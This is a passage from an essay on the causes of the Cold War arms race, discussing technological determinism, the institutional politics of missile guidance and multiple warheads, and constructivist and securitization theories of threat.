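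Some of York's evidence points away from determinism. The Soviet Union had deployed about 70 interceptors, all around Moscow, and the American reply was due to add about 5,000 warheads. If every interceptor had worked perfectly, the Soviet Union could have stopped 1.4 per cent of the additional warheads. Engineering made multiple warheads possible, but it did not determine how many the United States would add. In *Race to Oblivion* (1970), from which Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York* reprints passages, York wrote that the technology of the arms race has "a life of its own" and owes little to political decisions. He also wrote there that unilateral American decisions had set the rate and scale of most steps in the race. The two statements are compatible if technology determines which weapons can be built and governments decide how many to build.

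York was most deterministic about accuracy, which in his view had affected the arms race more than any other technological factor except the hydrogen bomb. The German V-2 of 1944 missed by about 4 miles over a range of 200. In the mid-1950s American planners expected a miss of 5 miles over 5,000, and by 1970 the usual miss over that range was a quarter of a mile. Accuracy relative to range improved twentyfold at each step, or 400-fold in about 25 years.

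Against a hardened target such as a missile silo, equivalent explosive power grows with the cube of accuracy, so halving the miss distance is like using a warhead eight times as powerful. York calculated that tripling the accuracy makes up for a warhead 25 times weaker, and improving it 4.6 times makes up for one 100 times weaker. A cautious Soviet planner who extended the trend in accuracy would have concluded, without knowing anything about American intentions, that American missiles designed for retaliation would soon be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Donald MacKenzie's study of missile guidance later disputed that the trend was a natural one.

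Panofsky (1981), another physicist who knew the weapons well, argued instead in *Science, technology and the arms race* that the nuclear build-up continued because the superpowers used nuclear weapons mainly as political tools and did not relate them to the destruction they could cause. Scholars of the period described this disagreement as a debate between technological "push" and political "pull". *Technology, Politics and the Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1987), a philosophy dissertation, argues that the opposition was out of date because technology and politics had become interwoven in the superpower rivalry. York's account supports this view from about 1965, but technological push is easier to see in the first few years.

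### Starting before the rival does

Marek Thee, a peace researcher in Oslo, made the fullest case for technology push. In *Military Technology, Military Strategy and the Arms Race* (1986), Thee argued that military research and development had become a driving force of the arms race in its own right. Laboratories with steady funding keep producing new possibilities, and because modern weapons take a long time to develop, governments have a reason to pursue those possibilities early.

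Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop and a rival can hide its programme until flight tests begin in the seventh year. A state that waits for the tests before starting work will have its own weapon seven years after the rival does. To avoid the gap, the state would have to begin when the rival begins, but it cannot observe when that is. The best it can do is begin when the rival could begin, and its best evidence about what a rival could do is usually the work of its own laboratories. A discovery at home then looks like a warning about a threat abroad. American missile designers did this when they took Nike Zeus, an American missile defence project, as a reason to expect trouble from missile defences in general.

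In Richardson's equations, each state reacts to the arms its rival already has. States that reason as in this example react to forecasts, so both may begin the same weapon in the same year without either having provoked the other. Some rivalry is still necessary, since a state that feared nobody would not mind being seven years behind. Long development times make frightened states react more to the state of technology than to their rivals' conduct.

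The argument weakens as development times shorten. A state that could copy its rival's targeting software within a few months would have much less reason to build its own in advance, although it would still need trained people, data and suitable drones.

### Civilian progress

Thee's argument suggests that governments could slow an arms race by cutting military research. Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, doubted that this would be enough. In *An Introduction to Strategic Studies* (1987), he argued that civilian progress alone keeps making existing weapons obsolete. Engines, materials and electronics improve because people want better cars and computers, and armies can use the results.

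Two states might, for example, agree to freeze the number of their missiles. Ten years later, better commercial electronics could let either state halve the miss distance of its existing missiles, which by York's arithmetic would be like making each warhead eight times as powerful. Neither would have broken the agreement, but both would have reason to worry. Reppy (1990), in *The Technological Imperative in Strategic Thought*, summarises the book as arguing that technological change constantly upsets attempts at stable deterrence, and that states cannot escape the security dilemma because nobody can stem the flow of civilian technology into armed forces.

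Buzan's argument suits AI better than it suited most weapons of 1987. Hegseth made much the same argument when he attributed the spread of cheap precision weapons to cheap computing and commercial manufacturing.

Reppy disagreed with Buzan's conclusion, arguing that new technology results from social and political choices, so governments can control it politically. This argument is strong for a particular weapon, because a legislature must vote money for it every year. It is weaker for something like computing, which advances through decisions that thousands of firms in many countries make without missiles in mind. Buzan moved some way towards the critics in 1998, rewriting the book with Eric Herring as *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* and trying to remove its determinism.

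### Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to rehabilitate the idea in a 2015 article. Dafoe observed that scholars mostly used "technological determinism" as a term of abuse to dismiss arguments they disliked. Dafoe used it for any claim that puts greater emphasis on technology's tendency to develop autonomously or to shape society. By that definition, determinism is a matter of degree, and a claim can be determinist without denying that human choice matters.

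The argument starts with the word "technology", which people often use in different senses. If a railway is only rails and engines, it seems odd to say that railways changed war. If it also includes timetables, telegraph clerks and a general staff that plans mobilisation around them, the claim is easier to believe, but much of the cause is then human organisation. Dafoe then separates the different determinist claims, so that evidence against one does not count against all of them.

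Dafoe argues that constructivist and determinist explanations can both be correct, because constructivist ones, which trace technology to social choices, tend to hold at small scales and determinist ones at large scales. In York's story, a historian who studied the offices where engineers first proposed to aim warheads separately would find arguments, ambitions and accidents, and would conclude that people had made the MIRV and might not have. A historian who compared the two superpowers over thirty years would find that both ended up with missiles carrying multiple warheads. *Dilemmas of Determinism* likewise attributes part of the quarrel between philosophers and historians to the scale at which they work.

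A standard objection to strict determinists, which Lin-Greenberg passes on to students, is that they do not explain how technology causes change. Dafoe proposes a mechanism called military-economic adaptationism. Military and economic competition confines societies to certain paths, because those that do without a useful technology lose wars or markets to those that adopt it. The losers then copy the winners or fall under their control.

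Competition can spread a technology in this way even if nobody wants it. Suppose a hundred states all dislike weapons that fire without a person's approval, but ten have them, perhaps because of a reckless minister or a lost war. In each round of rivalry, a state with the weapons is one and a half times as likely to survive or attract imitators as a state without them. The ratio of states with the weapons to states without them therefore grows by half each round. It rises from 10 to 90 at the start to more than 6 to 1 after ten rounds, when about 86 of the hundred states have the weapons, although all still dislike them.

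Dislike of the weapons can still make a difference. If a fifth of the states that have them give them up after every round, the number of owners settles at 40. If a third do, the weapons gradually disappear. But if fiercer competition means the weapons triple a state's chances, the number settles at 50 even when a third of owners give them up each round. In this example, competition doesn't determine the outcome by itself, but the fiercer it is, the greater the disadvantage of refusing the weapons.

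Dafoe treats military-economic adaptationism as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which societies produce many arrangements of people and machines and their environment selects among them. The result looks determinist if that environment is war and trade, and constructivist if it consists mostly of people's tastes and beliefs. Dafoe counts constructivist theories as special cases too.

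In Dafoe's version, technology drives arms races through rivalry, and the determinist account overlaps with the security dilemma. Both depend on anarchy, but in the security dilemma states act on what they expect, while military selection depends on what happens to them. A government that feels no fear may still end up with a weapon because governments without it fared badly. A weapon that alarms rivals but is useless in battle could spread through fear, though military selection would tend to weed it out.

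In Dafoe's version, technology works through competition, so countries without serious enemies should buy armed drones later than countries with dangerous neighbours. Scholars can check this against data on technology adoption.

### Weapons that states could have built and did not

Some weapons were feasible but never entered service, which is an obvious difficulty for the technological imperative. Some of the examples come from York's own career. The US Air Force wanted a nuclear-powered bomber and the B-70, a very fast high-altitude bomber. York thought the existing B-52 was quite sufficient, and neither new aircraft joined the bomber force. Sweden worked on nuclear weapons for years and then stopped. Other weapons were adopted only after resistance. According to Lin-Greenberg, officers resisted the machine gun even after industry could make it, because it threatened their idea of the gentleman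 soldier. Armies first used it in colonial wars, against people whom they often regarded as less than human.

A determinist can reply that competition selects useful weapons, and that the bombers lost out to missiles. This is reasonable, but it is circular if the only evidence that a weapon was not useful is that nobody built it. To avoid this, a determinist has to say in advance how much a weapon would improve a state's chances of winning. Military experts disagreed about that for the machine gun until 1914, and they disagree about it now for fully autonomous weapons.

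Dafoe has a stronger reply, because the theory makes exceptions likely where competition is weak. Sweden had some indirect protection from the balance between the superpowers. Japan's rulers let firearms development stagnate during two centuries of peace and near-isolation after the 1630s, then rearmed rapidly once American warships appeared in 1853. The machine gun also supports the idea of scale, since officers delayed it for decades but could not keep it out of the First World War. Germ weapons are a harder test, because they have long been feasible and few states now admit to wanting them.

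The first agreement to limit the weapons in York's story gives some support to both sides of the debate over determinism. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each to two ABM sites, so governments could restrain a promising technology when they chose to do so together. Yet the United States kept adding MIRVs, although the treaty had capped the Soviet defences that had justified them. The cause may have been technological momentum or, equally, people who had become attached to the weapon, and determinism alone gives no way to distinguish these explanations.

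### "We had no choice"

The moral objection to determinism is that it excuses decision-makers. A minister who says that autonomous weapons are inevitable does not have to defend the decision to buy them. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars of technology have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in determinism, and have more recently studied how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. In his 1961 farewell address, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become captive to "a scientific-technological elite". York took this to mean that the public should be wary of accepting the claims and analyses of "hard sell technologists". He recalled with relief that Eisenhower, a professional soldier, shared his doubts about seeking technical solutions to what were really political problems.

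Determinists can answer that they are able to describe a pressure without approving of it. Dafoe hopes that taking determinism seriously will make people better at shaping technology, and the mechanism gives some reason to think so. If competition puts those who refuse at a disadvantage, an official who wants to refuse can look for rivals who would refuse at the same time. But using determinism as an excuse can also be self-fulfilling. When two governments each announce that the other is certain to build a weapon, each makes the other less confident of its restraint, and in the stag hunt that is enough to make both of them arm.

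### Does technology decide wars?

York feared that weapons might remove humans from decisions altogether. As missiles became more accurate, each side might protect its own by launching them as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Leaders would have between a few minutes and about 20 minutes to decide, so the choice would fall to a computer or "a pre-programmed President". York quoted the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who had complained that systems for controlling arms were becoming increasingly independent of the people who created them. This is a case of technology shaping politics, though governments had built the missiles and put them within reach of each other.

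Military historians have been less receptive to the claim that weapons decide who wins. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018), Trevor Dupuy, an American historian who analysed combat quantitatively, thought that a commander who neglected technology would suffer for it, but doubted that technology itself had decided success or failure in battle. He saw the hydrogen bomb as the one possible exception. Colin Gray, quoted by Lin-Greenberg, took a similar view of the causes of war, writing that "Policy makes war, not types of weapons". However, Alfred Nobel and many other inventors thought that a weapon too horrible to use might end war, or at least restrain it, according to Roland's *War and Technology* (2009).

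Historians who would reject determinism if asked can still slip into it. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, attributes this partly to how much military historians write about tactics, strategy, leadership and soldiers' experience, so that technology sometimes does not appear to cause anything. Yet the soldiers and politicians in these books, and in current military policy, often see technology as transformative. Walton finds this determinism clearest in writing on "revolutions in military affairs", sudden changes in how armies fight, where technology is at least part of the explanation and sometimes all of it. An author who divides the past into the ages of gunpowder, the machine gun and nuclear weapons treats technology as the main cause of change without having argued for it.

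Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic and recommends more careful language. A historian can, for instance, call a weapon effective without calling it decisive. The distinction also matters outside universities, because a general who has learned from military history that the side with the newest weapons wins has a reason to ask for them before anyone has checked what the enemy is building.

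## Institutions and interests: how particular weapons came to be chosen

In the early 1950s the United States feared the Soviet Union and had engineers who thought long-range ballistic missiles were possible, but the Air Force preferred bombers, and cruise missiles that flew like aircraft. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, traces how a small group of enthusiasts changed this. They pointed out that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city even if it missed by miles, warned of Soviet missiles, and got new offices set up to build American ones. Fear and engineering both helped, but they were not enough until people inside the government took up the cause.

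Legislators, who want contracts for their districts, also influence which weapons are chosen, alongside the armed services, laboratories and firms. *The Many Lines of Defense*, an article on American procurement, describes a shifting balance among the firms that build weapons, the services that use them and the legislators who fund them. It rejects both the view that weapons follow directly from strategic need and the view that a united military-industrial complex dictates them.

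Beauman (2020) reproduces a passage from MacKenzie's book that shows how far such interests might go. If nuclear war had broken out early in 1961, 170 American nuclear weapons would have been aimed at Moscow, far more than were needed to destroy it. MacKenzie thinks this was because no branch of the armed services wanted to give up the Soviet capital for a less prestigious target. MacKenzie warns that the story is poorly documented, but thinks it typical of nuclear politics, which resembles office politics.

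### Selling a black box

A ballistic missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so its guidance system has to get the speed and direction right before they stop. With radio guidance, ground stations track the missile and send it corrections. Inertial guidance, which engineers called a black box, works entirely on board. Gyroscopes hold a small platform steady, accelerometers on the platform measure the missile's acceleration, and a computer uses those measurements to work out its speed and position. Since the system needs no outside signals, an enemy cannot jam it.

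Many physicists doubted that anyone could navigate by inertial instruments alone. George Gamow, who advised the US Air Force on guidance, argued that the military was wasting its money, because an instrument in a closed box cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity. If an aircraft's platform tilts by a sixtieth of a degree, the accelerometers register a small part of gravity as forward acceleration, and after an hour an uncorrected system is wrong by about 18 kilometres. Engineers eventually got round this by tuning the platform to swing like a pendulum as long as the Earth's radius, which keeps pointing to the Earth's centre however the aircraft accelerates.

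Charles Stark Draper, who ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), needed continued funding before anyone had shown that his guidance equipment would work. Koch and Chanoch (2011), drawing on MacKenzie, describe how he arranged a classified conference on the subject and invited Gamow and the Air Force's other contractors in the field. Gamow did not come, the others treated his absence as an admission of error, and the funding continued. Koch and Chanoch conclude that Draper's word alone was enough to silence the critics. That seems too strong, since Draper also showed that the equipment could work. According to the laboratory's successor, also named Draper, he flew from Massachusetts to California in 1953 in a bomber guided by it.

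MacKenzie argues that the demand for inertial guidance developed along with the technology. Before people thought a navigational black box was possible, armies needed one only in the sense that they needed anti-gravity. Draper had to create customers as well as the instrument, and a graduate programme at MIT helped. Its students joined what MacKenzie calls the "guidance mafia", an informal network of Air Force officers and engineers committed to inertial guidance.

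The "guidance mafia", which favored inertial guidance, won the contest over intercontinental missiles although experts regarded radio guidance as more accurate. The radio link was vulnerable, and the group argued that accuracy did not matter much if the plan was to deliver one enormous blow to the Soviet Union. After radio guidance was abandoned, the same community spent the next three decades making inertial guidance more accurate.

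### The natural trajectory

MacKenzie calls steady improvement of the kind York measured in accuracy a "self-fulfilling prophecy", although it looks like the working of a natural law. A laboratory predicts that it can halve the miss distance. The Air Force pays for the work and engineers spend their careers on it because they believe the prediction, so the miss distance halves. The next prediction is then easier to believe, while rival methods get too little money for anyone to find out how well they would work. The guidance system for the MX, an intercontinental missile deployed in 1986, existed before the government chose to develop the missile.

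Aircraft navigation supports the argument. Aircraft also used gyroscopes and accelerometers, but their buyers accepted a drift of about one mile for each hour of flight. Manufacturers competed to make navigation systems smaller, cheaper and more reliable. An observer who knew only the aircraft market would have concluded that inertial navigation naturally progresses towards low cost. MacKenzie accepts that physics limits what engineers can do, but the limits left room for both kinds of progress, and the customers chose between them.

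The Air Force and the Navy also disagreed about how accurate missiles needed to be. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, a strategy known as counterforce, and a miss of half a mile usually meant failure. The Navy's first submarine missile, Polaris, was meant to survive a Soviet attack and then destroy cities. The Special Projects Office, which developed Polaris, cared more about reliability and meeting its schedule than about accuracy. It had also fought the Air Force over nuclear missions in the 1950s and did not want to compete for the Air Force's targets.

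Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe the consequences in a 2016 essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. In the 1960s civilians in the Pentagon wanted the next submarine missile, Poseidon, to carry large, accurate warheads that could destroy hardened targets. The head of Special Projects promised to double the accuracy of Polaris, but only as a "goal", so that nobody could blame the office for missing it. The office then produced a study showing that a much smaller warhead would be enough if a new system corrected the missile's course by sighting a star. Once it had permission for the smaller warhead, the office joined members of Congress who opposed counterforce, and together they pressed President Nixon into disavowing such intentions. The star-sighting system, which had been the argument for the smaller warhead, was dropped.

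Special Projects got what it wanted. Poseidon was twice as accurate as Polaris, but each of its warheads had a yield of 40 kilotons, compared with 600 for Polaris. By York's rule, explosive power against a silo grows with the cube of accuracy, so doubling the accuracy made 40 kilotons equivalent to 320. A Poseidon warhead was therefore only about half as good at destroying a silo as the Polaris warhead it replaced.

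The Pentagon's civilians won later. They required the next missile, Trident I, to be as accurate at 4,000 nautical miles as Poseidon was at 2,000, which made a demand for accuracy look like a demand for range. For Trident II, which went to sea in 1990, they insisted on the accuracy of the MX and a 475-kiloton warhead. By the essay's rough figures, Trident II was four times as accurate as Poseidon and its warhead was 12 times as powerful, which made each warhead about 750 times as effective against a silo. The rest of the Navy did not object once it knew the missile would not take money from shipbuilding.

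### How test results became facts

All these arguments relied on figures for missile accuracy that no one could test under wartime conditions. The usual measure is circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. American crews fired test missiles towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have crossed the Arctic, where gravity differs slightly. Engineers therefore had to estimate wartime accuracy from test flights, radio measurements and models of the Earth's gravity.

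Suppose half the test warheads land within 100 metres of the target, but an error in the gravity model would shift every warhead 300 metres to one side on the Arctic route. The published figure of 100 metres would be correct for Kwajalein and badly wrong for a silo in Siberia, and more tests in the Pacific would not reveal the error.

Whether the missiles would work was partly a matter of trust. In 1962 the Navy fired a Polaris with a live warhead, which exploded over the Pacific. The United States could not repeat the test because a treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere the following year. Senator Barry Goldwater and General Curtis LeMay, who both favoured bombers, were sceptical about missiles.

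MacKenzie found a pattern in who believed the figures, and called it the "certainty trough". The engineers who produced the figures knew their weak points and had some doubts, while outsiders hostile to the programme had many. The people in between, who used the figures and were committed to the missiles, were the most certain. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, notes that people used the same uncertainty to argue for bombers, for cancelling the MX, for radio guidance and for bigger warheads.

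Loukissas objects that this reasoning traps the reader in relativism. If interests shape technical facts, they presumably shape MacKenzie's facts as well. But MacKenzie's claim is narrower. Missiles did become more accurate, and a gyroscope's drift does not depend on who pays for it. Testing relies on assumptions, though, and organisations decide which ones to accept and when to stop checking. An outsider can examine those decisions and still accept that where a warhead lands is a matter of fact. Chaudhury (2019), in *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, suggests studying AI and synthetic biology the way MacKenzie studied military testing.

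### Multiple warheads and their reluctant customers

York traced the MIRV to a contest between American missile designers and American designers of missile defences. But designers could not deploy it by themselves, and the services that would have to buy it had doubts at first. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) is the standard study of the decision, and Green and Long draw heavily on it.

Strategic Air Command, which operated the Air Force's bombers and missiles, disliked exchanging one large warhead for several small ones, and some of its officers did not want to depend on a complicated gadget. The Air Force staff saw that multiple warheads would weaken its case for buying more missiles, since one missile with three warheads could do the work of three missiles. It turned to the MIRV only when that case had become hopeless. Pentagon civilians pressed the Air Force to accept the MIRV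 and in return agreed to pay for a multi-megaton warhead it wanted. In the Navy, most officers regarded nuclear missiles as secondary to their real work of fighting at sea and feared for the shipbuilding budget. The Secretary of the Navy, Paul Nitze, had to bring in outside pressure to get Poseidon approved.

Interests therefore both promoted and slowed the MIRV. The military does not always want every new weapon, so an institutional explanation has to specify which institution wanted what. In a chapter on India in the same Stimson Center volume, Rajesh Basrur and Jaganath Sankaran find a simpler alignment of interests. They name China's modernisation as the main foreign reason for India's interest in multiple warheads, but expect India to field them largely because of technological momentum and because decision-makers defer to the country's defence scientists.

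### Keeping the production line open

Firms' interests are more predictable than generals'. When a factory finishes one weapon, the firm needs an order for another or it will have to dismiss the workforce. Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, calls the resulting pressure on the government the "follow-on" imperative. The government places a new order as the old one runs out, often for a similar weapon. Lockheed, for instance, built Polaris, then Poseidon, then Trident. Kurth also describes a "bail-out" imperative for companies in financial trouble.

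Such a sequence proves little by itself, because a government that feared its rival would also replace old missiles and might reasonably choose an experienced builder again. The timing of the order is better evidence. If production ends in 1970 and the rival unveils a new weapon in 1975, an order in 1970 suggests the follow-on imperative, while one in 1976 suggests a reaction to the rival.

Kurth tested strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. His own economic explanation helped explain many of them but did not easily fit the MIRV, for which strategic and bureaucratic explanations seemed more plausible. He concluded that no single theory was adequate. Because he reported the limits of his own theory, his findings in its favor are easier to trust.

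### Innovation from below and from above

Studies of American procurement cannot show whether other countries choose weapons in the same way. Matthew Evangelista, in *Innovation and the Arms Race*, compared the superpowers using declassified intelligence, the memoirs of weapons designers and the taped recollections of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. He found that the United States usually introduced new military technology and the Soviet Union usually reacted.

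Evangelista's dissertation, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, explains how weapons are chosen by comparing American and Soviet decisions in the 1950s on tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In the United States, scientists and military officials propose a weapon, build strong support for it in the bureaucracy, and only then justify it by pointing to a foreign threat. In the Soviet Union, centralisation and secrecy between departments discouraged initiative from below, so new weapons depended on orders from the top, which tended to follow foreign developments.

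On this evidence, the two sides of a single arms race can have different causes. Richardson's equations can represent this if the two states react differently. Suppose that the United States ignores Soviet arms (k = 0) but has strong internal reasons to build (g = 40), while the Soviet Union reacts to American arms (k = 0.5) and has weaker internal reasons (g = 10). With a = 1 for both, the United States settles at 40 and the Soviet Union at 0.5 × 40 + 10 = 30. If the Soviet Union's internal reasons disappear, it drops to 20 and the United States stays at 40. If instead the American internal reasons weaken to g = 10, the United States drops to 10 and the Soviet Union to 15. In such a race, only American restraint would have reduced arms on both sides.

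In practice, American governments did not ignore the Soviet Union, which sometimes developed a weapon first, as it did with the intercontinental missile. Evangelista's finding describes the usual pattern, and the evidence from tactical nuclear weapons may not apply to weapons that Soviet leaders cared about more.

### Would the missiles have become accurate anyway?

Both superpowers ended the Cold War with missiles that could destroy silos, despite having different laboratories, armed services and political systems. Draper's conference and the manoeuvres of Special Projects may therefore explain little beyond the details of the weapons. Dietrich Schroeer, a physicist who reviewed MacKenzie's book for the American Physical Society in 1994, accepted that no single path of development was inevitable. But he thought that because several methods could have made missiles accurate, governments were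 under great pressure to pursue accuracy, whichever method engineers used. Even the Navy gave way to this pressure as its missiles' range grew, because longer flights needed better guidance just to keep accuracy constant. Dafoe's point about scale is a general form of this objection.

Green and Long make a different case against domestic explanations. They find that American services and legislators obstructed silo-destroying weapons at least as often as they supported them, and that successive administrations kept pushing for the weapons because of international politics. Nixon worried that allies would lose their nerve if the United States looked second best. James Schlesinger, who promoted accurate missiles as defense secretary, privately dismissed the danger of a Soviet strike on American silos, but thought that "simple people look at the difference in numbers and see us behind". Green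 later extended the argument in a book on the nuclear competition of the 1970s. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, he argues that states had rational reasons to seek nuclear advantages, including reassuring allies and gaining leverage in a crisis.

MacKenzie's defenders can reply that the outcome was less uniform than it looks. France and China also had ballistic missiles and reason to fear a superpower, but they did not pursue silo-destroying accuracy in the same way. Their forces were too small for a strategy of attacking silos to make sense, which suggests that accuracy depended on a choice of strategy and a large budget as well as on the state of engineering. And if the Soviet Union usually copied American initiatives, as Evangelista found, we would expect the two arsenals to be similar even if the initiative began in a laboratory in Massachusetts.

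Jervis's example of a safe world depended on submarine missiles being inaccurate, and in the 1970s they were inaccurate partly because the Navy's Special Projects office had wanted them that way. Although Jervis treated the difficulty of telling a retaliatory weapon from an offensive one as a condition that states face, the office helped determine how well Soviet planners could do so.

Schroeer, Green and Long are still right about the general direction. The Navy resisted for about 20 years, until people with a view of the whole competition overruled it. Institutions seem to explain which missiles the United States built, when it built them and what warheads they carried better than they explain why it wanted to compete.

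### Programmes older than their threats

The most direct evidence for institutional causes is a programme that began before the threat said to justify it. According to York, the MIRV is a fair example, because the Soviet missile defences that justified its deployment had little to do with its origins.

But a frightened state may also start early, because weapons take a long time to develop, as Thee described. Historians therefore need to know what a programme's supporters believed when it started. If the early papers contain a forecast of Soviet defences, fear may have been a motive from the beginning. If they are mainly about what the laboratory could do next, and the Soviet forecast appears when the supporters need money for production, the programme followed the sequence Evangelista describes. Historians can ask the same question about scientists who advised governments to start biological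 weapons programmes and about firms that sell AI to armed forces.

Another sign is a justification that keeps changing while the weapon stays the same. According to MacKenzie, the Air Force's main concern was to find a convincing strategic reason for the manned bomber after missiles had taken over much of its work. In the mid-1970s the service campaigned for the B-1 bomber and gave the MX lower priority, though Green and Long consider the MX much the more potent weapon. Goldwater, an Air Force reservist, made a deal with congressional opponents of the MX in which they supported the bomber and he supported a rule against putting the missile in silos. The rule helped delay the MX for years. A government worried only about Soviet missiles would have had little reason to prefer the bomber.

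Weapons programmes can also outlast the threats used to justify them, as American MIRVs did after a treaty capped Soviet missile defences. In July 1990, as the Cold War was ending, MacKenzie warned that careers and contracts might sustain nuclear arsenals, and that the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries could provide a new rationale for them. The Cato Institute (2013), a libertarian think tank that favours lower military spending, argued that the United States could rely on submarines alone and save roughly $20 billion a year. It claimed that officials had invented some of the reasons for also keeping bombers and land-based missiles, partly to manage quarrels within the Pentagon.

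Keeping a weapon after its threat has faded is weaker evidence of institutional interests than developing one before the threat appeared, because a cautious government may keep the weapon in case the threat returns. Keeping a missile also costs less than developing one. But supporters must cite some threat whether they want to develop a weapon or keep it, since Congress is unlikely to pay for a missile merely because a laboratory wants to build it.

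## Constructed insecurity: threats made by those who name them

Whether Congress believes a laboratory's account of a threat depends partly on whose weapons the laboratory describes. In *Constructing International Politics*, Alexander Wendt (1995) pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are its friends and the North Koreans are not.

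Wendt is a constructivist, meaning he thinks states' aims and fears come largely from shared ideas about who is a friend and who is an enemy. *Anarchy is What States Make of it* (1992) had set out the argument. Realists such as Kenneth Waltz hold that under anarchy each state must provide for its own security, a condition Waltz called self-help, and that suspicion and competition follow. Wendt accepted that states mostly lived in such a world, but he thought they had made it by the way they treated each other. He saw self-help as an institution, meaning a settled set of expectations. Anarchy permits war because nothing prevents it, but something else has to make one state attack another.

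Wendt imagines two states that meet for the first time. Each wants to survive, and neither wants conquest. A realist would advise each to assume the worst, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replies that people could not live together if they made every decision that way, since he could not even be certain of walking to class safely. Instead, he argues, people act on how likely harm is, which they judge from what others do. One state makes a gesture, perhaps by moving troops forward or laying down arms. The other considers what the gesture involves and what it would mean by the same gesture, then responds. After many exchanges, each has stable expectations of the other.

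His example is a visit by aliens. If they arrive in a thousand spaceships and destroy New York, people will treat them as enemies. If they arrive in a single ship and seem to say they come in peace, people will stay alert but probably try to reassure them in return.

Waiting for a new neighbour's first gesture is sensible only if the state could survive a hostile one. The state can watch for a while if defence has the advantage, but if a first strike would be decisive, it has to guess the neighbour's intentions before seeing any gesture. Jervis's offence-defence balance therefore matters from the beginning. Wendt shows that anarchy alone does not make states enemies, but not that weapons are irrelevant.

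### When the aims change

In Jervis's account, frightened states know what they want and are unsure only about each other. Wendt thinks what they want can change too. In what he calls a competitive security system, each state sees its rival's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, each state cares only about how it fares itself. In a cooperative system, each state sees the others' safety as partly its own responsibility.

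Wendt notes that choice theorists might describe this as interdependent utilities, meaning that one party's satisfaction depends on how well the other does. Stag hunt payoffs can show the effect. Suppose that a state in a competitive system subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, and a state in a cooperative system adds half.

| Security system | Both refrain | State refrains alone | State arms alone | Both arm | Chance of rival's restraint needed for the state to refrain |
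|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | None is enough |
| Individualistic | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cooperative | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | About 0.17 |

The weapons are the same in all three rows. In the competitive system, the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring a state about its rival's intentions would no longer persuade it to refrain. The game changes as soon as a state subtracts more than a third of its rival's payoff from its own. In the cooperative system, a state refrains even if it thinks its rival will probably arm.

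On this view, arming can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A state that arms because it expects hostility frightens its neighbour, and after enough rounds each may come to want the other weaker. Richardson's equations leave this out because they hold each state's grievance, g, constant throughout the race.

Wendt concedes that a single aggressive state can force the rest to compete, because one predator "will best a hundred pacifists". The wider damage depends on what the other states have already learned about each other. States that trust each other may defend the victim together, while suspicious states will find it hard to form an alliance and may quarrel once the aggressor has gone.

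Wendt's suggestions for dealing with the aggressor are less convincing. He suggests that appeasement and reassurance might change a state that became aggressive partly because others had victimised it, as he thinks may be true of Nazi Germany. Britain's concessions to Hitler rested on much the same hope, and they failed. Explaining how a state became hostile does not show that its hostility can be reversed in time. Wendt accepts the general point, writing in 1995 that states cannot necessarily escape a social structure just because they made it.

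### The speaker and the audience

Wendt deliberately sets domestic politics aside in his theory, so he says little about who inside a state decides that a neighbour is dangerous. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde took up this question in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the best-known book of the Copenhagen School. They used the term securitization for presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts exceptional measures.

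A speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something people value, such as the state or the nation, will not survive without immediate action. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can take steps it could not otherwise justify, such as spending money in secret or suspending ordinary rules. If the audience refuses it, the speaker has made only an attempt, which the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move.

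According to Stritzel (2007), the school names three conditions that help an attempt succeed. The claim should have the familiar form of a warning, with a danger, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should hold a position that makes people listen. It also helps if people already see the subject of the claim as dangerous, so it is easier to raise an alarm about tanks than about tractors.

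Calling a threat "existential" changes what the speaker has to prove. Suppose an audience puts the chance of a rival's restraint at 0.6, and the state should refrain if that chance is at least 0.5. A speaker who wants the state to arm could try to lower the estimate, but evidence about the rival may contradict a lower figure. The speaker could instead argue that the state would cease to exist if it refrained alone. That claim alone raises the threshold to 0.99, so people who still think the rival will probably refrain now have reason to arm. Wendt's objection that possibility is not the same as probability applies to alarms of this kind.

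Scholars disagree about what a speaker does by naming a threat. *WMD WMD WMD securitisation through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases* traces the problem to the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between acts that are complete once the words are spoken, such as promising, and acts that depend on the words' effect, such as convincing someone. The Copenhagen School began by treating securitization as the first kind of act, but its 1998 account, in which a speaker argues and an audience becomes convinced, is closer to the second. An official could create a threat simply by announcing it if securitization worked like a promise, but could fail if it depends on persuading an audience.

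The title of the same article refers to the repetition of a label. "Weapons of mass destruction" covers nuclear bombs, which can destroy a city, and chemical shells, which usually cannot. A speaker who uses the term can present evidence of chemical shells and leave listeners thinking of a nuclear explosion. "Dual-use" can be similarly ambiguous, since a customs officer uses it for a category of goods and a politician may use it to suggest a hidden weapon.

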